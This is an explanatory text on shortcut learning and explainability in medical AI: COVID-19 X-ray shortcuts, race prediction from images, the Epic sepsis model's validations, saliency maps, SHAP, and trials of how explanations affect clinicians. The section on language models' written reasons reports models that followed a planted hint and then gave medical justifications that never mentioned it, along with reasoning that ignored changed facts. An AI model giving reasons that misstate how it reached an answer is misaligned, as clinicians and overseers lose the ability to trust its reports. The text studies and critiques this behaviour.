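Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues reported that such ink marks could raise a network's melanoma scores. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later paper, says that marks beside several harmless moles led a network to rate them as more suspicious, and its specificity fell significantly. This was probably because marks had appeared more often beside melanomas in the training photographs. A clinic that knows about the problem can photograph the mole before marking the skin.

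During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers in a hurry took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this kind of model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a set of 408 that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. The model lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained a model on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region, and found a similar drop when they tested it on the original images. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a neural network, generalised no better.

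DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause with saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image said to have influenced the output. The maps often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. To test whether the markers affected the model's output, they swapped them between an X-ray from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. In the pair shown in the paper, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect.

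The model made some use of the lungs. The maps sometimes highlighted them, and DeGrave and colleagues attributed a minority of its performance to real signs of disease. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, made a stronger claim when it announced the published version, writing that the models "ignored clinically significant indicators".

Researchers have since built tools to find such problems before training begins. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between images of infected and uninfected patients in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A collection that passes these checks may still contain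 shortcuts that no network was trained to detect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents free software that flags images in large collections for a person to review.

Even a careful developer can't assume a model will keep working at its own hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another, although both sets came from the same institution and were collected over overlapping periods.

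### Race, read from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from other hospitals, although radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

The researchers tried to find out how the networks did this. Body mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, diagnoses and body build together 0.65. The networks still succeeded when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, or kept only one-ninth of the picture. They also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted no consistent region.

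Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's race from medical images. Their result shows that the images contain information about race, which a diagnostic network might use as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that diagnostic networks do so. They cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. They found no new disparities themselves, so their remark that models "appear to make use of this capability" goes beyond their evidence.

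An explanation may exist even though researchers haven't found one. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well at other institutions but predicted race much less well. It concludes that the networks had inferred race from other characteristics that differed between the groups. Ultrasound may contain less information about race than X-rays do, so this result doesn't settle the question for X-rays.

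### Google's retinopathy system in Thai clinics

Before Google's neural network arrived, nurses in Thai clinics photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist, who typically replied within one or two weeks if the pictures looked normal. The network could give an answer while the patient waited. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to see how the system worked in practice.

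Google designed the system to reject photographs below a certain quality, since a guess from a blurred picture could be dangerous. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab. Real life was a different story* (2020) reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

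The system also had to send each picture over the internet for analysis, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an earlier accuracy test, analysed 25,326 images from the Thai screening programme. All were good enough to grade, so the test could not have revealed the trouble with rejected images. The nurses complained about wasted time and unnecessary journeys, but some welcomed the network's opinion because they hoped it would support their own readings in front of doctors who, one nurse said, "don't believe us".

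A larger study ran in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reported that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients. Almost a third of the patients were referred, for reasons including poor images and weak eyesight as well as disease, so an accurate network could still create a good deal of work. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 commentary on the study, noted that slow connections and camera problems still had no validated solutions.

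### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, built a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes it as a penalised logistic regression, which keeps the model's weights small to limit overfitting, based on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers published a test of it.

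*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. The table shows the results with the alert threshold set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

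| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and its positive predictive value was 12%. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly to most of the 843. The alert could have prompted earlier treatment for only the other 183, or one in every 38 patients flagged, with or without sepsis. Alerts that are so rarely useful are likely to cause alert fatigue among staff.

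Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports the company's view that a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also raise the share of sepsis cases missed above 67%, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC. Epic also said the model might have helped the 183 patients, which is a fair point if staff can cope with the other alerts.

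Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. When a later Michigan study used only data from before patients with sepsis had received any treatment or tests, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

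Results elsewhere varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments in Texas, and that half of its correct alerts came at or after the onset of sepsis. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in published tests.

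### What a look inside could have revealed

The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who saw this could have guessed that the model would partly reflect clinicians' own suspicions, much as a reader of the pneumonia rules had spotted the asthma problem. The Michigan researchers objected to the model's opacity, meaning commercial secrecy rather than mathematical complexity, though Epic says its customers could see the full formula. Researchers could find the 12% and 67% figures only by comparing the model's alerts with what happened to patients, not by reading the formula.

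Inspection can reveal some shortcuts that external validation misses. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network trained on X-rays of treated patients may learn to rely on the tube. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could pass tests at many of them and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department. A saliency map that highlighted the tube would give a radiologist good reason to doubt the network. DeGrave and colleagues make a similar point about a patient's sex, which a network can detect at any hospital and might use as a clue to infection.

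The pneumonia network was harder to check by inspection, because the features that identified the hospital were spread across most of the image. Inspection revealed the metal token, but measuring the drop in performance required a test in Indiana. Researchers found no usable explanation when they inspected how networks detected race. In Thailand, even a perfect explanation of the network's reasoning would not have fixed the poor lighting and internet connection, and finding those problems required watching the nurses at work.

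### The second version of the sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version that replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. This kind of model is usually much harder to read than a logistic regression. Hospitals can retrain the new version on their own patients' data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the updated sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the model's threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

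| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUC was only slightly lower when the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. An editorial on the 2021 study had warned that hospitals might find it impossible to validate more complex models themselves, but these four sites did so. The alert threshold varied so much between them that a hospital copying another's could easily get far too many alerts or far too few.

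False alarms remain common, since at least 74% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, who made up to 30% of cases at one site. The alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

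In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of live alerts by running the new version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Over 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected. Some of the new model's accuracy may therefore still come from following what doctors had already done.

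By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

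## Explaining a network's output: methods, tests and effects on clinicians

A network that reads chest X-rays returns a number, such as a 0.87 probability of pneumonia, which the doctor must then interpret. Developers who want to offer more can replace the network with an interpretable model or add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the network gives its output. Post-hoc explanations are popular because they leave the original model and its accuracy unchanged. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) report in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* that the methods medical researchers mostly use are Grad-CAM for images and SHAP for tables of patient data. In experiments, such explanations usually make clinicians trust a model more, but they are much less reliable at helping clinicians notice when the model is wrong.

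### From a gradient to a coloured image

The simplest kind of saliency map colours each pixel by its gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. In training, backpropagation calculates how the error depends on each weight. To make a saliency map, the computer keeps the weights fixed and uses the same method to calculate how the score depends on each pixel.

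Take the patch of retina from the convolution example, where a haemorrhage darkens the top three rows of columns 4 and 5. The filter, which subtracts the pixels on its right from those on its left, gave final results of 0, 8, 8 in the top row, 0, 2, 2 in the middle row and zeros in the bottom row. Suppose the network adds these up and multiplies by 0.1, for a haemorrhage score of 2.0. The map then comes about like this:

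1. If the pixel in row 2, column 4 brightens from 2 to 3, two of the positive results each fall by 1. The score drops from 2.0 to 1.8, so this pixel's gradient is -0.2.
2. If the pixel in row 1, column 2 brightens by 1, only one positive result changes, and it rises. This pixel's gradient is 0.1.
3. The pixels in row 5 affect only results that the network has set to 0, so their gradient is 0.
4. The computer drops the minus signs and converts the sizes into colours, here strong red for 0.2, pale red for 0.1 and no colour for 0.

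| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | none | pale | pale | pale | pale |
| Row 2 | none | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Row 3 | none | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Row 4 | none | pale | pale | pale | pale |
| Row 5 | none | none | none | none | none |

The map colours the healthy retina in columns 2 and 3 as strongly as the haemorrhage, because this network responds to the contrast between them. A doctor who assumed the network had detected blood wherever the map is red would be wrong about half of the red area.

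Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, each showing where one complex pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, which measures how much the pattern matters to the score, and then adds the grids together. If one square of the image has a strength of 5 for a pattern with weight 0.4, and 3 for a pattern with weight −0.2, its total is 5 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to 0 and stretches the result over the original picture. With a seven-by-seven grid and an image 224 pixels wide, each square covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is larger than many of the things doctors look for. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, notes that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. It also says that ordinary saliency maps are often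 noisy and can change substantially when the image changes slightly.

Both methods show where, and neither shows what. Red over a lung could mean that the network has found fluid or a chest tube.

### Sharing out a prediction with Shapley values

A Shapley value is one finding's share of the credit for a model's prediction about a patient. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payment among people who had earned it together. If a model predicts the risk of death from pneumonia using two facts, that the patient is over 80 and has low blood pressure, Shapley values divide the credit for the prediction between them.

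| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10% |
| Age over 80 | 16% |
| Low blood pressure | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

The two facts together raise the risk by 30 points, but each is worth more when the other is present, so the credit depends on which comes first. If the model learns the age first, age adds 6 points and blood pressure then adds 24. If it learns the blood pressure first, that adds 10 and age then adds 20. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

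age = (6 + 20) / 2 = 13 points

blood pressure = (24 + 10) / 2 = 17 points

The shares always add up to the whole difference, here 30 points. Ten facts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so programs such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, use shortcuts or estimate the averages from a sample.

Most models need a value for every fact about a patient, so when SHAP leaves a fact out, it commonly substitutes values from other patients and averages the predictions. This can create patients who could not exist, such as a pregnant 85-year-old. The model's output for such a patient means little, but it still affects the share of the prediction that SHAP assigns to each fact.

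Even an exact Shapley value describes only the model. Had the Pittsburgh team applied SHAP to its pneumonia network, asthma would presumably have received a negative value, but the chart would not have shown the role of intensive care. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of SHAP and of LIME, a related method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one patient. Both methods show which features most influenced a prediction but not the associations the model has learned, and people may mistake the results for humanlike reasoning.

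Clinicians seem to like SHAP anyway. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German heart professionals three explanations of a prediction that a patient with heart failure was about to get worse. Most preferred SHAP's bar chart. They also valued counterfactuals, which state what would have to be different for the prediction to change, though Haas and colleagues caution against reading these as treatment advice. The professionals found Anchors too superficial. An anchor is a short IF-THEN condition that is enough to fix the prediction, so it looks much like one of MYCIN's rules. Haas and colleagues asked about preferences in interviews but did not test whether the bar chart led to better decisions. They also cite a review of 213 heart studies that used such explanations, and almost half of those studies did not evaluate the explanations.

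### A model with curves instead of weights

The additive model that Caruana and colleagues applied to the pneumonia data in 2015 needs no separate explanation. It resembles logistic regression, which gives each finding one weight, but it gives each finding a curve. To score a patient, the computer reads one number off each curve, adds them up with a constant and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the constant is -2.5, an age of 82 adds 0.8, a temperature of 40°C adds 0.3, and asthma subtracts 0.4:

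total = −2.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −1.8

probability = 1 / (1 + e^1.8) ≈ 14%

A doctor who knows why the asthma figure is misleading can set it to 0 without changing anything else in the model, and the predicted risk becomes 20%.

The computer learns the curves with boosted trees, as in the later Epic sepsis model, but each tree uses only one finding. The computer can therefore add up all the trees for age and draw the result as a single graph. In the pneumonia model, this graph is low and flat until about 50, climbs slowly until the mid-60s and then rises steeply. Some findings matter mainly in combination, so the team added ten pairs of findings, each readable as a coloured grid. Together with the graphs for the 46 single findings, that made 56 pictures.

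| Model | AUC for death from pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many large decision trees) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees, without the restriction | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single findings only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

The readable models did slightly better than the opaque ones, but some of the people who invented the method ran the comparison. On a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, the additive model with pairs tied with boosted trees at 0.78. That model used almost 4,000 variables, which produce too many graphs for anyone to look through, but a doctor can still ask for the few that contributed most to one patient's score.

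As with the older pneumonia models, these results apply to tables of findings and provide little evidence about images. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would be easy to read but useless, because the same pixel can show a rib in one patient and a tumour in another.

A curve also shows an association, which may not be causal. When two findings usually occur together, the computer can divide their effect between the two curves in several ways that predict equally well.

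### Do saliency maps depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanation methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of its reasoning should look completely different afterwards. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM did change. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant that blocks negative signals on the way back and produces attractively sharp pictures, stayed much the same until the randomisation reached the lowest layers.

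They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with each image. Some methods again produced maps like those from networks trained on the correct labels. They noted that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces similar images. People find such a map convincing because it outlines the object they were already looking at.

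A method that fails the test cannot be explaining what the network learned, but one that passes may still mislead. The team used everyday photographs and simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality. A second group of radiologists marked the same images to show how closely experts match one another. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

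A doctor should therefore not use such a map to find a small nodule. It is harder to tell whether the maps accurately showed what the network relied on. If a network relies on a metal token in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate map will highlight the token and match the radiologists' outlines poorly. A poor match can therefore mean either that the map misrepresents the network or that the network relies on the wrong part of the image.

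A 2026 study in the journal *Diagnostics* used images of lymph node tissue to test how well explanations match pathologists' judgement and how faithful they are to the network. According to Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026), the study compared four explanation methods with 2,847 annotations by pathologists. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, matched the pathologists best, with a score of 0.52 where 1 is a perfect match. For two regions of equal size, that score means about two-thirds of each lies inside the other. SHAP was the most faithful to the network on a test that damages the parts of the image an explanation ranks highest and records how far the output falls. Yesil Science concludes that no single tool can have both properties, which is a broad conclusion to draw from four methods and one collection of images. The result does show that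 a doctor's sense that a map looks right is a poor guide to whether it is faithful to the network.

### A language model's written reasons

Large language models, the networks behind programs such as ChatGPT, can answer a medical question and write out their reasons in medical English. Researchers call this step-by-step text a chain of thought. It can include the kind of reason that the Stanford team wanted from MYCIN and could not get, such as that tetracycline discolours children's teeth. But while MYCIN printed the rules it had actually used, a language model produces its reasons the same way it produces any other text, and they may not describe how it reached the answer.

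Afolabi and colleagues tested three leading models of 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. In one experiment, the researchers added a hint to each question, a line stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, and gave medical reasons for an answer they had evidently taken from the hint. An honest explanation would mention the hint, even though a model might reasonably treat it as an instruction from the user.

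Another of their experiments is weaker evidence. They deleted the elements of each question that the model had cited in its reasoning, one at a time, and only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes this as consistent with reasons made up after the fact. It could also mean that exam questions contain more clues than are needed to answer them. A good doctor would suspect meningitis from any two of fever, a stiff neck and cloudy spinal fluid. Afolabi and colleagues add that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but this compares the rate of corrected answers among the few questions a model had got wrong with the rate of new errors among the many it had got right. Average accuracy fell by one to five points.

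Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the medical facts in questions, for example by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding or changing the patient's age. In 72.9% of these edits, the model's written reasoning did not mention the new fact and its answer stayed the same. In one case, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, and the model still reasoned about the acute form. Damaging the chain of thought or leaving it out made almost no difference to accuracy.

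The 72.9% figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so many edits may have changed details that a sensible explanation would leave out. The 72.9% figure also comes from 11 small models that anyone can download, and it varied from 26% to 96% between them. Xu and colleagues could not calculate it for the three commercial models in their study because they had no access to those models' reasoning text.

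*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that on clinical questions, models' correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than their wrong ones. Perhaps a model that has effectively memorised an answer can produce it without using the steps it writes down.

A model's stated reason can still be a good argument even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its output. If a model writes that a shadow on a scan is too smooth for a tumour, a radiologist can check this by looking at the shadow. But the radiologist cannot treat the text as evidence that the model used the right features of the scan, or that it will do so for the next patient.

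### Trusting more and trusting correctly

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, rejecting advice that is right, is often called underreliance. An explanation that only makes people trust a model more will reduce underreliance but increase automation bias.

Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and gets 80 right. A doctor accepts 72 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones, and is therefore right about 86 patients. The developers then add a persuasive explanation to each answer, and the doctor accepts them all. The doctor now trusts the program more but is right about only 80 patients. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this hazard the "white box paradox", in which a convincing explanation of wrong advice can create unwarranted trust in the system.

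Researchers have studied trust much more often than safety. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that explicitly examined whether explanations affected clinicians' trust, and 24 of them reported a positive effect. Only six studies examined safety, of which two found that explanations helped and two found that they did harm. Clinicians' approval of an explanation also doesn't show that it works. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognises genetic conditions from faces, clinicians found the support useful, but it had little effect on how well they diagnosed.

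Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, draw on earlier work to distinguish two reasons for trust. A clinician may trust a model because its reasoning resembles their own, or because it has a good record. The psychologists they interviewed at a Danish online clinic wanted both. They liked seeing which questionnaire answers counted for and against a diagnosis, and asked for continuing data on the model's performance. Explanations such as saliency maps encourage the first kind of trust, which is unfounded if the map or the written reasons do not reflect how the model reached its output.

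### Explanations of a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested the strongest practical argument for explanations, that they let doctors catch a model that is using a shortcut. In the experiment, 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients, they also saw predictions from either a standard model or one with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays, which for the biased model highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

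Without any model, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Model | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, and that improvement was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not prove that heat maps are useless. But clinicians who saw them still did about nine points worse than with no model, which makes the heat maps a weak safeguard.

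The heat maps had shown, to anyone who knew how to read them, that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the image. Similar maps had helped DeGrave's team find shortcuts in a COVID-19 model, but that team was looking for faults, had many images to compare and could alter them to check. A doctor sees one patient at a time and is trying to make a diagnosis. An explanation that helps people audit a model before a hospital installs it may therefore be nearly useless to those who work with it afterwards.

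Heat maps can also make doctors less vigilant. Haas and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists with heat maps made more accurate diagnoses than radiologists without them, but overruled the model less often when it was wrong. The benefit of heat maps when the model was right outweighed the harm when it was wrong, which will be true only while the model is right often enough.

### Brain scans with marks on them

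A trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 had a more favourable result. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises it, and *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same trial. In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person read every scan three times in separate sessions, once with no advice, once with a prediction alone, and once with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The advice was right in 80% of cases.

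Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no advice. A reader who would otherwise get 80% right would get about 88% right with it. The benefit was greatest on difficult scans that did show bleeding. The marks also reduced underreliance, according to Gaube and colleagues, and participants rated advice with marks as more useful than a prediction alone. They did not read the scans significantly faster, perhaps because they spent time checking the marks.

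The figure of 1.84 comes from comparing correct, marked advice with no advice, so it combines the effect of the marks with the effect of being told the right answer. It also excludes cases where the advice was wrong.

The trial's other main finding, that doctors lost more by ignoring correct advice than by following incorrect advice, depends partly on the trial's design. When advice is right four times out of five, doctors have four times as many chances to ignore correct advice as to follow incorrect advice. With a model as unreliable as the first Epic sepsis model, they could easily lose more by following incorrect advice.

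Still, marks might work here even though heat maps did so little against Jabbour's biased model, because a radiologist can check a mark that points to a bleed by looking for blood at that spot, without knowing anything about the network. Radiologists could also check the ImageChecker's marks on mammograms by looking, but those marks did not make them more accurate in everyday screening. The brain-scan trial took place outside ordinary hospital work, and its participants, whose average age was 28.5, were mostly early in their careers.

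Less specialised doctors may gain the most from this kind of advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports an earlier experiment with chest X-rays, in which annotated advice helped doctors outside radiology more than it helped radiologists. The doctors rated the advice's quality about the same whether they were told it came from a computer or a person, so they showed no particular distrust of machines.

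### Written reasons, tested on doctors and the public

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each. One group worked alone. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

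| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (top of the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that these reasons helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, which seems to have narrowed the radiologists' thinking to the five diseases on it. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasons as with the plain diagnosis, which gave hardly any reasons.

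Some of the advantage must come from the model itself, which was right more often when it had to write out its steps. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect. When they adjusted for whether the advice was right, step-by-step reasons still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasons had no significant effect, though this also discarded the cases in which advice could have mattered most. All four groups, including the one given the best format, were less accurate than the model alone.

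An experiment on skin disease suggests that a model's written explanations are riskier for people who cannot check them. For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, either alone first and then with a model's advice, or in the reverse order. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy.

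| What accompanied the prediction | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written reasons from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations raised trust without improving judgement. The written reasons gave the best overall result because the model was right for 10 of every 12 images. With a less accurate model, the written reasons could have given the worst overall result.

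The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph from hundreds of possible answers. Without advice, they ranked the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases, and advice raised this by about 21 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with a prediction alone and 17.7 with a prediction and written reasons, but this difference was not statistically significant. Zewe's article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, which is true only of the averages.

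Wrong advice barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, which Xu, Hu and colleagues also interpret as resilience. However, the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not have fallen far, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not have changed it. Written reasons brought the physicians' confidence more closely into line with their accuracy, which is better evidence of sound judgement. But when physicians saw the advice before forming their own opinion, written reasons also produced the largest increase in the share who were right only when the model was.

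### A model's record on similar patients

A doctor can also judge how far to trust a model from its results, without an explanation of its reasoning. Developers usually supply only the model's overall accuracy. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing a model's performance. Participants made better decisions when told how the model had done on similar earlier cases, especially when the model was confident but wrong, while the overall accuracy figure did not improve their decisions.

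Suppose a model is right for 90% of all patients but for only 55% of those who have had lung surgery. Seeing only the overall figure may lead a doctor to accept the model's advice for every patient. With the local figure, the doctor can see that the model does little better than a coin toss for patients who have had lung surgery. A saliency map might not reveal this difference, because it could look ordinary for both groups.

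The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. This separates understanding a model from knowing when to rely on it, which arguments about opaque models often treat together. Gurney and colleagues apply the finding to physicians, but they describe the 272 people in the study only as participants, so the study needs to be repeated with clinicians and real cases.

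Clinicians may also differ in what helps them. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied a model that estimates the age of a fetus from an image and explains its estimates by comparison with typical examples. Clinicians varied in how much they trusted and relied on the model, and in how well they performed with it.

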